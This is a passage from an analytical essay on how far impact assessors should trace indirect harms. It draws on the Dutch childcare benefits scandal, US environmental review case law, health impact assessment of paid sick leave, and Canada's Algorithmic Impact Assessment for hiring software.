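Both kinds of error would make a real effect look smaller. Let *a* be the share of registered victims who were not victims, and *b* the share of matched families who were. If the mislabelled families otherwise had the same risk as the rest:

Observed effect = true effect × (1 − a − b)

If *a* were 45 percent, as NRC's figures imply for everyone compensated, and *b* were 10 percent, CBS would measure only 45 percent of the true effect. A real increase of 2 points would appear as 0.9 points. Correcting for this would raise the top of the confidence interval from 1.3 points to about 2.9 and move the bottom further below zero. If the true effect were zero, the mistakes would not change the measured effect, so they are not evidence that the scandal harmed anyone.

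The right value of *a* for the CBS study could be much lower than 45 percent, for two reasons. First, officials had fully reviewed the files in its sample, though NRC's sources said that ministers had stopped them from using the letter records. Second, a parent who received a warning letter may still have had to repay €20,000 she could not afford. Compensating her might have broken the government's own rules, but a study of what sudden debt does to families should still count her as a victim.

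### What the Hamer committee found

For *Erfenis van onrecht* (2025), the Commissie Toeslagen en Uithuisplaatsingen, chaired by Mariëtte Hamer, spoke to 35 children and 61 parents from families where a child had been in care. According to DutchNews.nl, the committee concluded that the scandal had played a crucial role in the removals. Debts had led to mental illness, lost jobs and fights between parents. More people had then reported the families to social services, and officials had recommended taking the children into care.

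The families had volunteered, and parents who blamed the scandal had more reason to come forward than those who thought the removal had other causes. By the time of the interviews, everyone also knew that the government had wronged these families, which can change how people explain what happened even when they remember the events accurately. The committee also had no comparison group of families with similar problems but no false debt. Commissie Toeslagen en Uithuisplaatsingen's *Bijlagen Erfenis van onrecht* (2025) includes CBS's explanation of why it chose not to make its data available.

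DutchNews.nl reports a stronger finding, that none of these children would have gone into care if someone had dealt with the effects of the accusations earlier. In a debate recorded by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, one member put it more cautiously, saying the committee had found that a large share of the removals were avoidable. In both versions, the committee was comparing what happened with what would have happened if the families had got help in time, whereas CBS was comparing it with what would have happened if they had never become victims. A removal can be avoidable without being an effect of the scandal, because good help might have kept a child at home even where the parents' problems had begun long before the debt.

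The interviews are better evidence of what the removals did to the children. Some dropped out of school, developed lasting mental problems or lost their relationship with their parents, and many no longer trusted the government. The committee expected this distrust to affect the young people's own children if they ever needed help. In June 2025 the government acknowledged the additional suffering and announced support for these young people (Government of the Netherlands, *Government acknowledges additional suffering of children placed in care*, 2025).

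### An average near zero and harm to individuals

Even if CBS's estimate were exactly right, some families could have lost their children because of the scandal. The average effect is a net figure:

Average effect = share who got an order because of the scandal − share who avoided one because of it

If a false debt led to an order for 41 of the 4,100 families and prevented one for another 41, the average effect would be zero. A false debt could have prevented an order if a parent who no longer trusted officials stayed away from doctors and social workers, leaving fewer people to report a concern. There is no evidence on how often this happened, and avoiding an order this way would not necessarily have been good for the child. CBS says it cannot rule out individual cases in which the scandal led to an order.

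The inspectorate's cases and the CBS study are therefore compatible. Together they indicate that the false debts probably contributed to some orders but probably did not cause most of them. Nobody can yet say how many children would have stayed at home without the debts. An assessor would need both kinds of evidence, because the average hides these families and the interviews do not show how common they are.

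A better study would include the size of each debt and the dates on which the authority collected it, treat removals as a separate outcome, and exclude from the comparison group anyone later recognised as a victim. Struycken told parliament in April 2025 that the government would consider whether more research was needed (*Antwoorden Kamervragen over het artikel "Scherpe kritiek op onderzoek Jeugdbescherming"*, 2025). A temporary law, which expires on 1 January 2027, lets researchers use the list of victims' children whom courts removed. According to de Rechtspraak, the law does not cover other parents' children, so researchers cannot use it to build a comparison group.

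### Health, divorce and debt

CBS did not examine whether the scandal damaged victims' health, relationships or finances. In 19 of the 20 families the inspectorate studied, problems with work, housing, school, health or relationships occurred together after the false debt, but many of these problems had started earlier. The scandal may also have harmed the children's own finances. Ministerie van Financiën's *Kabinetsreactie op het rapport 'Het is niet jouw (studie)schuld!'* (2026) is the government's response to a report by five children's ombudsmen on student debt and the scandal.

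CBS already holds much of the data it would need to study these harms. To describe families before the false debts, it collected records of mental health care, prescriptions for psychiatric drugs, changes of partner, house moves and court-supervised debt relief. It could look up the same records for the years afterwards.

Some of these outcomes would be easier to study than child protection orders because they are more common. In 31 percent of victims' households, someone had received mental health care in the three years before. With the same number of families and the same method, CBS would have had an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise to about 35 percent, an increase of roughly an eighth. For orders, it could reliably detect only an increase of more than two-fifths.

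## American environmental review: how far down the chain an assessor must look

An assessor working before deployment has to decide how many steps ahead to look, whereas CBS could follow Dutch families for as long as its records lasted. American courts have argued about this for decades under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA). The law, signed on 1 January 1970, requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them. If the effects could be significant, the agency must publish an *environmental impact statement*. It can still approve a harmful project, because the law only requires it to study the effects first.

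NEPA is about changes to the physical environment, so it wouldn't cover the effects of a hiring system on applicants' health. The courts' reasoning about causes is still useful, because they also had to decide how far an assessor must trace a chain of effects.

### Direct, indirect and cumulative effects

In 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House body, issued regulations on which effects agencies had to study. *Direct effects* happen at the same time and place as the action that causes them. *Indirect effects* happen later or further away but are "still reasonably foreseeable". A *cumulative impact* is what the action adds to the effects of other past, present and foreseeable actions, whoever carries them out. If an agency builds a road, the construction noise is a direct effect, and the traffic from houses that developers later build beside it is an indirect one. A study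 of cumulative impact would add the road's exhaust to that from every other road nearby.

These definitions classify effects by time and distance, whereas the bookkeeper's depression is indirect because something else had to happen first. If waste drifts fifty miles down a river and kills fish there, the deaths are an indirect effect under the 1978 wording, even if no other event intervenes.

The regulations hardly changed for 40 years, according to *NEPA Without CEQ*. In 2020 the first Trump administration removed the separate definitions of direct and indirect effects and the requirement to consider cumulative ones. The Biden administration restored all three in 2022, but not the full 1978 text. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2025) then withdrew all the regulations from April 2025, and the Council made this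 final in January 2026. Agencies now follow their own rules and the Act itself, which still requires them to consider the "reasonably foreseeable" effects of what they propose.

The 1978 definitions required an effect to be "caused by" the action but did not define cause. The Supreme Court has addressed that question in three cases.

### Fear of a nuclear accident

In March 1979, one of the two nuclear plants at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania had a serious accident while the other was shut for refuelling. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept the undamaged plant closed while deciding whether to let it restart. An association of local residents argued that a restart would cause severe psychological harm. They said the accident had already left people with anxiety, a sense of helplessness, skin rashes and worsened ulcers. An appeals court ordered the commission to consider this harm, but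 the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed the order in *Metropolitan Edison Co. v. PANE* (1983).

The justices accepted that fear of an accident could make people ill, but held that NEPA requires a "reasonably close causal relationship" between a change in the physical environment and the harm. They compared this with *proximate cause*, the rule in injury cases that people are liable only for harms closely enough connected to what they did. The commission had already studied the plant's radiation, fog and warm water, and the effects of a possible accident. The residents' distress came from the risk of an accident and how they perceived it, and the Court thought this made the causal chain too long.

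In another of the Court's examples, which resembles the welfare cases, the federal health department makes its standards for hospitals so strict that many close, and people who can no longer afford care die. NEPA would not require a study of those deaths, however many there were, because they would not result from a change in the physical environment.

The Court also had practical reasons. Agencies would have to pay for psychiatric expertise they did not otherwise need, and would struggle to distinguish people made ill by a risk from people upset by a policy they opposed. These are reasons to limit an agency's workload, but they don't show that the causal link is weak. Wolff would also count living with the risk as a disadvantage in itself.

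The ruling left open whether agencies must consider some kinds of psychological harm. Justice Brennan agreed with the result but noted that distress caused directly by what people see or hear might be different. *Psychological harm after PANE* argues that agencies must still generally consider effects on mental health.

### Trucks that an agency could not turn away

The dispute in *Department of Transportation v. Public Citizen* (2004, reproduced on FindLaw) began with a ban on new permits for Mexican trucking firms to operate in the United States. In 2001 the President announced plans to lift the ban, but Congress barred the federal truck safety agency from processing applications until it had issued new safety rules. The agency studied the fumes from additional roadside inspections but not those from the Mexican trucks themselves.

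No truck could enter until the agency issued its rules, so the rules were a *but-for cause* of the trucks' exhaust (it would not have occurred without them). The Court unanimously held that this was not enough. By law, the agency had to register any firm that met the safety and insurance requirements, even if the firm polluted. Because the agency had no power to prevent the pollution, the Court treated the President's decision to lift the ban, along with the laws Congress had passed, as the legally relevant cause, rather than the agency.

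The Court also applied a "rule of reason", under which a study's value depends on whether it could help the agency decide. Knowing how much the trucks would pollute could not have changed what the agency was allowed to do.

The same case involved Clean Air Act rules that have separate tests for cause and control. Emissions are "caused by" an agency's action if they would not occur without it. For emissions that come later or farther away, there is a further test of whether the agency can practicably control them. Under these rules, an agency can help cause emissions that it has no practical way to control.

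### A railway and the oil it would carry

Seven counties in Utah and a railway company wanted to build an 88-mile line to carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin, bound for Gulf Coast refineries. The Surface Transportation Board, which approves new railways, published an impact statement in 2021 and then approved the line. The statement did not examine in detail the effects of additional drilling and refining. Eagle County, in Colorado, and several environmental groups challenged it.

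An appeals court ruled against the board because more oil production was the railway's "undisputed purpose" and because the court believed the board could refuse a line if its environmental harm outweighed its benefits (Kranz and Perls, *The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County*, 2025). In May 2025 the Supreme Court reversed that ruling 8–0, with Justice Gorsuch not participating (SCOTUSblog, *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*, 2025).

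Justice Kavanaugh, writing for five of the eight justices, held that courts must give agencies "substantial deference" over what to include in an impact statement. He also held that the board did not have to study drilling and refining, because these were separate projects that it did not regulate and that other companies would decide whether to start. This was so even if the projects were foreseeable or might never happen without the railway, because a separate project, he wrote, "breaks the chain of proximate causation". An agency may still have to study pollution from the project it is reviewing, even if that pollution flows miles down a river.

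Justice Sotomayor, joined by two others, reached the same result on narrower grounds (Congressional Research Service, *Deference Squared*, 2025). She thought the board could not lawfully have rejected the railway because of harm from the oil it would carry, since a railway has to carry whatever lawful freight its customers pay to ship. The appeals court had also considered what the board had power to prevent but had reached the opposite conclusion, so she and the appeals court disagreed mostly about the board's powers and very little about oil pollution.

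Both opinions assumed that other authorities would examine the drilling and refining when those projects needed approval. Kranz and Perls call it a "myth" that these effects are someone else's problem. Some later projects may be exempt from review, and most federal pollution laws deal with one source and one pollutant at a time. People who live near several refineries could be exposed to combined pollution that no agency has assessed, much as two hundred employers could turn down the same applicant without any of them seeing the pattern.

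Danko (2026), in *Recent U.S. Case Law*, counts 13 federal appeals rulings in 2025 after the Supreme Court's decision. Agencies won 12 outright and the other in part. Babst (2025), in *Thus Far, Lower Courts are Honoring the Supreme Court's NEPA Course Correction*, describes two pipeline cases in which judges accepted reviews that left out other facilities or projects. In June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission cut back its reviews of cumulative effects, and its head cited the Supreme Court's decision (Anchondo and Farah (2026), in *FERC slashes cumulative NEPA environmental reviews*).

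We can learn less about causation from this record than it seems, because a judge who defers to an agency's narrow study has not decided that a wider one would be wrong. Kranz and Perls point out that agencies may still study more than the minimum.

### Four places to stop

The cases contain at least four rules for deciding where to stop, and the rules disagree about the bookkeeper's extra months out of work, her depression and her higher blood pressure. Assume that an interview would have got her the job. The table applies each rule to her employer:

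| Rule | Six more months without work | Depression | Higher blood pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could the employer have foreseen it? | Yes | Yes, for some applicants | Perhaps |
| Is the causal link close? | Yes | Doubtful | Probably not |
| Could the employer have prevented it? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is the chain free of other people's choices? | Not if other firms rejected her | Not if other firms rejected her | No |

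*Foreseeability* depends on whether we ask about one person or many. If the employer rejects thousands of people, it can expect some of them to be out of work for longer and a few to become depressed as a result, even though it can't predict that any particular applicant will. Picchio and Ubaldi's review supports a small average effect of that kind. The test also has to be what a reasonably well-informed employer would expect, because otherwise a firm could shorten its list of harms by staying uninformed.

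*Closeness of cause* is harder to apply because the Supreme Court has never said how many steps are too many. One way to measure it is the chance that a wrongful rejection leads to the harm. Assume again that one wrongful rejection in 20 costs someone a job, and suppose that one in ten of those people becomes depressed as a result. (Both figures are invented.) The chance is then 1 in 200, which sounds remote. But if a vendor's software wrongly rejects 100,000 people, the result is 500 cases of depression, before subtracting any benefit to those who got the jobs instead. Because closeness is measured per person, it doesn't reflect how many people are affected, which is a serious weakness when one program screens millions of applications.

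Under the *power to prevent the harm* rule, the whole chain counts, however long, because the employer could have had a recruiter read her application. But the employer would have had to reject most applicants anyway, so the rule covers only the harm that a different method would have avoided. It also excludes harm from decisions that the law dictates. A hospital that screens out nurses without a licence is in much the same position as the truck agency.

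In Sotomayor's version, the law may also limit how the employer can act on what it learned. An American employer generally can't ask applicants about their medical history before offering a job, so it couldn't pick out those most likely to fall ill. It could still change its cut-off for everyone.

The last rule ends the chain at another actor's free decision, such as an oil company's decision to drill. Applied strictly, it ends the vendor's part when the employer rejects her, and the employer's part when the next firm does. Her decision to stop collecting her tablets would leave the rise in her blood pressure outside the chain. But some of these decisions are less free than others. If the next firm uses the same vendor, it may have rejected her on the same score without anyone reading her application. If she stopped collecting the tablets because she had lost income and couldn't afford them,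 it would be odd to say that her decision cancels the effect of the lost income.

An assessor would rarely count anything beyond the lost job if a harm had to pass all four tests, but would also count the effect on the worker's blood pressure if passing one were enough.

### An argument for looking further

Hellman (2017) argues in *Indirect Discrimination and the Duty to Avoid Compounding Injustice* that we have a general duty to avoid compounding injustice, and that some practices with a disparate impact are wrong because they compound it. An employer that marks applicants down for gaps in their work histories might therefore have a duty to them, even though it did not cause the gaps. Hellman draws on a 1969 case in which an appeals court stopped a paper company from using a seniority system that kept Black workers out of its better-paid jobs. The court objected that such a system carried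 past discrimination into the present, though it allowed an exception for whatever safety and efficiency required.

Someone who wanted assessors to look further down the chain could build on that duty as follows:

1. Some applicants have weaker records because others treated them unjustly.
2. An employer that rejects them because of those records adds to what the injustice has cost them.
3. The employer has a duty to avoid this unless it has a strong enough reason.
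4. It can't know how much it is adding without finding out what happens to people after a rejection, including outside work.
5. Anyone with a duty to avoid a harm must make a reasonable effort to find out whether they are causing it.

The employer must therefore look beyond its own hiring decision. Hellman's duty is the third step of the argument, and the last two steps extend that duty to impact assessment.

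The argument applies to fewer people than it seems to. If the bookkeeper lost her old job because the firm lost its customers, perhaps nobody wronged her, in which case the duty does not cover her depression. It would cover people whose gaps came from illnesses caused by unjustly bad housing. An employer usually can't tell these applicants apart, and if it uses race or neighbourhood as a stand-in, it will misjudge some of them. In *Indirect Discrimination Is Not Necessarily Unjust*, Lippert-Rasmussen makes the related criticism that indirect discrimination concerns group averages, whereas justice is owed to individuals. This is a reason not to use a group's average to decide what any one applicant is owed. It is less of a problem for an assessor comparing two hiring methods, who needs to know only how many people each would harm and how badly.

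Critics could also say that the search would never end, since the bookkeeper's depression might strain her marriage, which might affect her child's schooling. The rule of reason partly answers this, because it lets the assessor stop when nothing further is likely to change the decision. If an employer is choosing between two cut-offs and finds that one does more damage to income, housing and mental health alike, it has little reason to study the applicants' children. If the two do similar damage, the later effects could matter.

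Another worry is that broad reviews will stall projects. In *People Against Nuclear Energy v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, the appeal over Three Mile Island, a judge accused the majority of giving the residents a "court-imposed paralysis of nuclear power". Kavanaugh complained in the railway case that opponents use environmental reviews to delay projects. But Kranz and Perls cite research that often traces long delays to understaffed agencies and overlapping standards. A law could also require an assessment of hiring software without letting anyone block the software in court until the assessment is perfect. Expense would still be a problem, since a small firm can't afford to follow its rejected applicants for years. The firm could use published estimates instead, or the software vendor could do one study for all its customers.

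The objection I would expect employers to press hardest is that they would be answering for other people's failures.

The bookkeeper might have stayed well if her landlord had given her more time, or if her doctor had noticed the uncollected prescriptions. But pointing out the employer's part does not excuse the landlord or the doctor. As with Robodebt, fixing any one of several failures might have prevented the harm, and if each party leaves the question to the others, nobody will ask it. The objection is much stronger against making the employer pay for the whole illness, because the employer would then also pay for the effects of the landlord's choices.

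### Recording a harm without assigning blame

Most of these objections are to holding the employer responsible for an illness, but an assessor can record the illness without blaming the employer. The Supreme Court allowed for this distinction in a footnote to the Three Mile Island case, which said that a causal link too weak to justify damages in an injury case might still deserve notice in an impact statement.

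In June 2025, for example, the Interior Department published its impact statement for an expansion of the Bull Mountains mine in Montana, which exports its coal to Japan and South Korea. Citing the railway decision, the department said it did not have to study the effects of burning the coal, because it had no control over the burning and the effects were too remote. But it had already finished some of that analysis and, according to Kranz and Perls, left it in the statement.

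An assessment of hiring software could do this deliberately. For each step in the chain, the assessor would write down the likely harm, the strength of the evidence, and who could prevent it. A regulator or court could then apply whichever stopping rule suited its purpose. This record would also help under laws, including some European AI rules, that cover harm caused "directly or indirectly" without defining how far "indirectly" goes.

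American environmental law gives only limited support for this approach. In the truck case, the challengers argued that a fuller study would inform the public even if the agency could not act on it. The Court replied that NEPA is meant mainly to improve the agency's own decisions. An assessment of hiring software could have a wider purpose, since a health department or a legislature might be able to act where the employer could not. But if applicants could use the assessment to sue, employers would have a reason to leave harms out, so someone else would probably have to write it.

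## Health impact assessment: a method built to cross sectors

Under American environmental law, an agency can leave an illness out of its review if another agency's decision came between its own decision and the illness. Assessors look for such illnesses in a *health impact assessment*. They study how a decision made outside health care, such as building a road or passing a labour law, could affect people's health, and which groups would gain or lose most. They usually do this before the decision is made, while the plan can still change.

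Lists of the steps vary slightly. In *screening*, assessors decide whether an assessment is worth doing. In *scoping*, they choose which effects to study, in whom, and with what data. In *appraisal*, the research itself, they judge the direction and size of each effect. They then recommend improvements to the plan and report their findings to the decision-makers and the public. Finally, in *monitoring*, they check what happened to people's health afterwards.

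A 2009 assessment of paid sick leave shows how this works for an employment policy. Nearly half of American workers had no paid sick days at the time. The Healthy Families Act, introduced in Congress that May, would have let workers at firms with 15 or more employees earn an hour of paid sick leave for every 30 hours worked, up to 56 hours a year.

Cook, Heller and colleagues (2009), in *A Health Impact Assessment of the Healthy Families Act of 2009*, assessed the bill for the San Francisco health department and Human Impact Partners, a nonprofit. They first considered whether the bill could have important health effects that lawmakers would otherwise overlook, whether they could finish the assessment in time, and whether lawmakers would be open to the results. Having assessed a similar Californian bill the year before helped them publish in June, a month after the bill appeared.

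### Drawing the arrows

To draw a *pathway diagram*, assessors start with the policy and ask what it would change first, then what that change would lead to, and so on until they reach an effect on health. Each arrow is a claim that one thing causes another, so assessors can turn it into a research question.

Cook and colleagues drew six scenarios. In the first, a sick worker with paid leave stays at home, rests and recovers. A worker without paid leave has two worse options. If she stays at home, she loses wages and perhaps her job, which could lead to hunger, bad housing or depression. If she goes to work, she may take longer to recover and infect other people. The remaining scenarios repeat these three for a worker whose child or parent is ill. One path through the diagram looks like this:

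No paid sick days → a cook works with a stomach infection → customers eat contaminated food → customers fall ill

For the appraisal, Cook and colleagues reviewed published research, analysed a national health survey from 2007 and held six focus groups. In the survey, 39 percent of workers with family incomes below $35,000 had paid sick days, compared with 73 percent of those with family incomes of $100,000 or more. In other data, only 15 percent of workers in food preparation and service jobs had them, and one sick worker in those jobs can infect many customers.

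They then graded the evidence for each outcome:

| Predicted effect of paid sick days | Evidence | Judgment |
|---|---|---|
| More workers take time off when ill | Consistent but limited | Highly likely |
| Less foodborne disease from restaurants | Consistent and sufficient | Highly likely |
| Less spread of flu | Adequate but indirect | Highly likely |
| More timely visits to a doctor | Limited | Likely |
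| Fewer emergency room visits | Limited | Likely, for insured workers |
| Fewer avoidable hospital stays | Insufficient | Plausible |

The evidence for the route through medical care gets weaker with each step. There is some evidence that workers with paid leave take time off when ill, less evidence that they see a doctor sooner, and no specific study of whether this keeps them out of hospital. A long chain can be doubtful even when each step is fairly likely to be right. If each of three steps has an 80 percent chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that all three are right is about 51 percent.

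Cook and colleagues also rated the size of each effect from 0 to 3. An effect got the top rating only if it would reach many people and could be serious or life-threatening, so a rare but fatal outcome might get a low rating. The ratings don't measure how many illnesses the law would prevent either.

For that, an assessor needs a number for every arrow. According to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Case Study*, the assessment found that people catch a third of flu cases at work or school. Suppose that half of those infections come from households without paid leave, that the law would keep a quarter of the sick people in those households at home, and that staying at home would prevent half of the infections they pass on. (These last three figures are invented.) The share of flu cases prevented would be:

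1/3 × 1/2 × 1/4 × 1/2 = about 2%

The total would be higher if it included the people those patients would have infected. Even so, Pew's summary that paid leave should make a pandemic less likely sounds much stronger than an effect of this size justifies.

### Weak evidence and advocacy

Much of the evidence compares people who have paid sick days with people who don't, and these groups differ in other ways. In the national survey, 95 percent of workers with paid sick days had health insurance, compared with 68 percent of workers without them, so a simple comparison of how often the two groups saw a doctor would partly measure the effect of insurance. For some outcomes, Cook and colleagues compared people with similar incomes and insurance, but employers who offer paid leave may also treat their staff better in ways the survey didn't record.

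The usual defence of including weak evidence is that lawmakers will vote anyway, and leaving out an uncertain effect amounts to counting it as zero. That is a good reason, as long as the conclusion reflects how weak the evidence is. Cook and colleagues acknowledged the gaps in the research, but still concluded that the best evidence "demonstrates" that the bill would have significant public health benefits. Their grades support that conclusion much better for restaurant infections than for hospital stays.

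Critics can also call the assessment a form of advocacy. The National Partnership for Women & Families, which supported the bill, commissioned the assessment. Five of its six reviewers also sat on its advisory committee, and the sixth worked for Human Impact Partners. The earlier Californian study also began with a request from supporters of California's bill, according to Human Impact Partners' *A Health Impact Assessment of the California Healthy Families, Healthy Workplaces Act* (2008).

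The findings could still be right. Supporters of a bill have a reason to pay for research on it, and readers can check the published methods. Scoping is the bigger danger, because assessors can't grade a causal link that is missing from the diagram. None of the six scenarios includes an employer cutting pay, hours or hiring to cover the cost of leave, though this could harm the same low-paid workers the bill was meant to help. An assessor of hiring software would make a similar mistake by leaving out the person hired in place of a rejected applicant. Asking employers, vendors and applicants to add links before the research starts would help, even if the evidence later showed that some of those links were wrong.

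### Do assessments change decisions?

Congress did not pass the 2009 bill. Human Impact Partners (2016) later said that its assessments had sparked research and advocacy. That is a more modest claim than saying they changed the law, and the group was describing its own work.

The influence of these assessments is hard to measure because screening favours decisions where officials seem willing to listen. If officials followed the recommendations in 60 of 100 cases, they might have done the same in 40 of those 60 without any assessment. A fair test would compare assessed decisions with similar ones that nobody assessed.

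Testing the predictions is easier in principle, because many American states and cities have since begun requiring paid sick leave at different times, and researchers can compare places as Wu and Meyer did in Indiana. But a forecast that "more workers" will take leave would be correct whether the number rose by 1 percent or by 50. An assessor who wants to learn from mistakes should publish a range, for example that emergency visits will fall by 1 to 4 percent.

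The cost depends largely on how much new data assessors collect. Cook and colleagues relied heavily on an existing government survey and their Californian work. An assessment of hiring software could similarly reuse published research on unemployment, but somebody would still have to find out how often the software keeps people out of work.

### Affected by AI without using it

Unlike workers without sick leave, who know they have none, many job applicants don't know that software rejected them. *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (Parikh, McCormick et al., 2026) addresses this problem with a distinction from air pollution research, where scientists measure both the pollution in a city's air and the amount each person breathes in. Similarly, *ambient AI exposure* reaches people through institutions and online platforms whether they want it or not, as when a lender uses software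 to score their application or a hospital uses it to decide who waits. *Personal AI exposure* comes from choosing to use AI, for example by asking a chatbot for health advice.

The bookkeeper has ambient exposure even if she has never used a chatbot, but most surveys would miss it. Parikh and colleagues use a survey of 1,163 American adults, 57 percent of whom used generative AI for at least one personal purpose. If a researcher compared the health of users and non-users, the bookkeeper would count as unexposed, and the harm that software did to her would make AI users look healthier by comparison. According to the paper, no nationally representative survey yet links even personal use to health outcomes.

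Earlier researchers had listed *digital determinants of health*, meaning features of digital life that affect health, such as access to broadband. One review that Parikh and colleagues cite identified 127 determinants that had emerged or changed with digital technology. They think such lists are useful but don't explain how to measure an effect, which depends partly on where AI sits in the causal chain. They describe four possible roles, shown here with examples from hiring:

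| Role of AI | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | It affects health | Software rejects an applicant, who becomes depressed |
| Mediator | It passes on the effect of something earlier | Illness leaves a gap in someone's work history, and software marks the gap down |
| Effect modifier | It makes another effect stronger or weaker | Losing a job does more damage where software keeps people with gaps out of work |
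| Confounder | It influences both a supposed cause and the outcome | A job site's ranking affects how many jobs people apply for and how often they face rejection |

How to analyse the data depends on whether the software is a confounder or a mediator. In a study of whether making more job applications causes depression, a researcher should compare people who saw similar rankings on the job site, because the ranking is a confounder. In a study of how illness affects income, the hiring score is a mediator, so comparing only people with the same score would hide the income that people lose because illness lowered their scores.

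### When one applicant's result depends on another's

Most health studies assume that a person's outcome depends only on their own treatment. Parikh and colleagues point out that AI breaks this assumption. For example, one person's activity can change what an algorithm shows their friends. Statisticians call this *interference*. It happens in hiring because applicants compete. If *a* is how the software treats someone, Ana's outcome is Y(a<sub>Ana</sub>, a<sub>Ben</sub>) rather than Y(a<sub>Ana</sub>), since she may get the job only if the software rejects Ben.

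Even a randomized trial can go wrong here. Suppose 1,000 people apply for 100 jobs, and employers normally hire 10 percent of them. Researchers randomly choose 500 applicants and have the software ignore gaps in their work histories. Employers then hire 60 people from this group and 40 from the other:

Apparent effect = 60/500 − 40/500 = 12% − 8% = 4 percentage points

If the software ignored everyone's gaps, there would still be only 100 jobs, so employers would again hire 10 percent and the new rule would not raise employment. Half of the apparent effect is a gain to the first group, and the other half is a loss to the second. To avoid this error, researchers could randomly assign whole towns to the old or new rule, provided that few people apply for jobs in other towns. They could then see whether total employment changed, and whether health improved because the jobs went to people who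 needed them more.

The assumption also fails when one name covers several treatments. A chatbot adapts to each user, a vendor may update its hiring model between one rejection and the next, and employers using the same model can set different cut-offs. A researcher would need to know the version and cut-off behind each decision, but companies hold those records. Parikh and colleagues want governments to require AI companies to share data, much as drug companies must keep monitoring drugs after they go on sale.

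Parikh and colleagues propose a research agenda and do not estimate how AI affects health. They focus mainly on generative AI and describe the mediator and effect-modifier roles as hypotheses that still need direct evidence. An assessor could use the paper to design a study of the bookkeeper's case, but not to quantify any of the causal links in it.

As of 2024, policymakers had made little use of public health methods for AI. Wagner and colleagues wrote that year that they knew of no one who had deliberately applied a public health perspective in developing AI governance. A review they cite found 78 themes in 638 sets of voluntary AI rules, of which five concerned health and none concerned public health.

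### Checking policies for suicide risk after Robodebt

Robodebt led campaigners in Australia to call for a narrower kind of health assessment that would cover all policies, including automated systems. In September 2024 Nieves Murray, the head of Suicide Prevention Australia, called for a federal law requiring officials to check all draft policies for suicide risk. She said "we would have saved lives" if such a law had existed before Robodebt (The Guardian, *Robodebt-linked deaths could have been prevented if policies assessed for suicide risks*, 2024).

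The National Suicide Prevention Office's *National Suicide Prevention Strategy 2025–2035* (2025) adopted the idea of a check, saying governments should consider how every policy could affect suicide before they endorse it. Its recommendation does not call for a law, but it does include creating a way to assess all new policies, advising officials on reducing the risks, and training them to understand how their own policy area relates to suicide.

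Progress has been slow. The Australian National Audit Office found that the strategy still had no implementation plan in September 2025. The health department agreed in principle to write one for its part of the work. Suicide Prevention Australia's *Beyond the Blueprint* (2026) listed the policy check among the actions still to come and repeated the call for a federal law.

New South Wales passed its own law, the *Suicide Prevention Act 2025* (NSW Parliament, 2025), which requires the state's Mental Health Commission to write statewide plans and government agencies to write their own. AAP reported that agencies have until 2027, and that the work will consider how the revenue agency deals with people under financial strain. The NSW Nationals, an opposition party, complain that nobody will draft the plans until well into 2027. An agency's plan could improve how it collects debts, but it is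 not the same as checking each new policy before launch.

An assessment of suicide risk might not have stopped Robodebt. The Cabinet proposal left out income averaging, so an assessor relying on it would not have known that the scheme would produce false debts. The assessor could still have seen that the government planned to question large numbers of people, many of them poor, about money from years earlier. That might have led to safeguards such as a phone number on the letters and a pause in debt collection for people in distress. But officials ignored legal warnings about the scheme, and could have ignored a health warning too.

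A rough calculation would have shown what was at stake. If each of the 867,000 planned reviews covered a different adult, we would expect about 130 suicides in the group in a year without the scheme, at the usual adult rate of 15 per 100,000. With an increase in risk that lasts a year:

Additional suicides = 130 × proportional increase in risk

An increase of 1 percent would mean about one additional death, 10 percent would mean 13, and 50 percent would mean 65. Nobody knew which percentage was right, but officials could have asked whether the expected savings justified the scheme at each one.

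Choosing a plausible percentage would require better evidence than officials now have. The national strategy reports that unemployed people are about twice as likely to die by suicide as employed people. It also cites modelling in which unemployment and underemployment (having fewer hours of work than one wants) directly caused nearly 20 percent of Australian suicides. To compare the two figures, let *p* be the share of people who are unemployed or underemployed, and RR their relative risk:

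Share of suicides due to exposure = p(RR − 1) ÷ [1 + p(RR − 1)]

Roughly 13 percent of Australian workers were in this position in the 2000s and 2010s. If their risk is double, the share is 0.13 ÷ 1.13, or about 12 percent. Even that figure assumes that underemployment is as dangerous as unemployment and that the whole difference in risk is causal. The 20 percent figure could still be right if unemployment also endangers relatives, or people who fear losing their jobs. But using 20 percent instead of 12 in a policy check would raise the number of deaths counted by more than half.

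## Impact assessments written for AI: what they ask about indirect harm

People who assess AI systems usually start with a form and mainly consider the effects its questions cover, whereas health impact assessors trace the chain of effects from a policy to people's health. Canada has such a form for federal departments, the European Union will soon require one from some organisations, and the international standards bodies ISO and IEC publish voluntary guidance. None of these requires an ordinary private firm, like the one that rejected the bookkeeper, to find out what happens to the people its software turns down.

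### Canada's points system

Canadian federal departments must complete the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, an online questionnaire, for any system, tool or statistical model that makes or supports an administrative decision about a client (Government of Canada, 2025). Private employers can use it voluntarily. Its code is open source (Government of Canada, *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*).

If a department screened job applicants with the software that rejected the bookkeeper, and its lawyers treated a rejection as an administrative decision, officials would answer 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. Twenty of the risk questions concern the decision's impact. Officials rate its likely effect on people's rights and freedoms, health and well-being, and economic interests on a scale from little or none to very high. They also say how long the effects will last and whether anyone can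 reverse them.

These are good questions, and few assessments ask the one about duration. A well-read official might rate the economic effect of a rejection as high and the health effect as moderate. But these would be separate ratings, and the scoring would not connect the lost income to the illness.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* sets out the points for each area:

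| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| Total | 65 | 169 |

The total, as a percentage of 169, puts the system in one of four levels. Up to 25 percent is Level I (little to no impact), up to 50 percent is Level II (moderate), up to 75 percent is Level III (high), and anything above that is Level IV (very high). Higher levels bring stricter requirements for peer review and human involvement.

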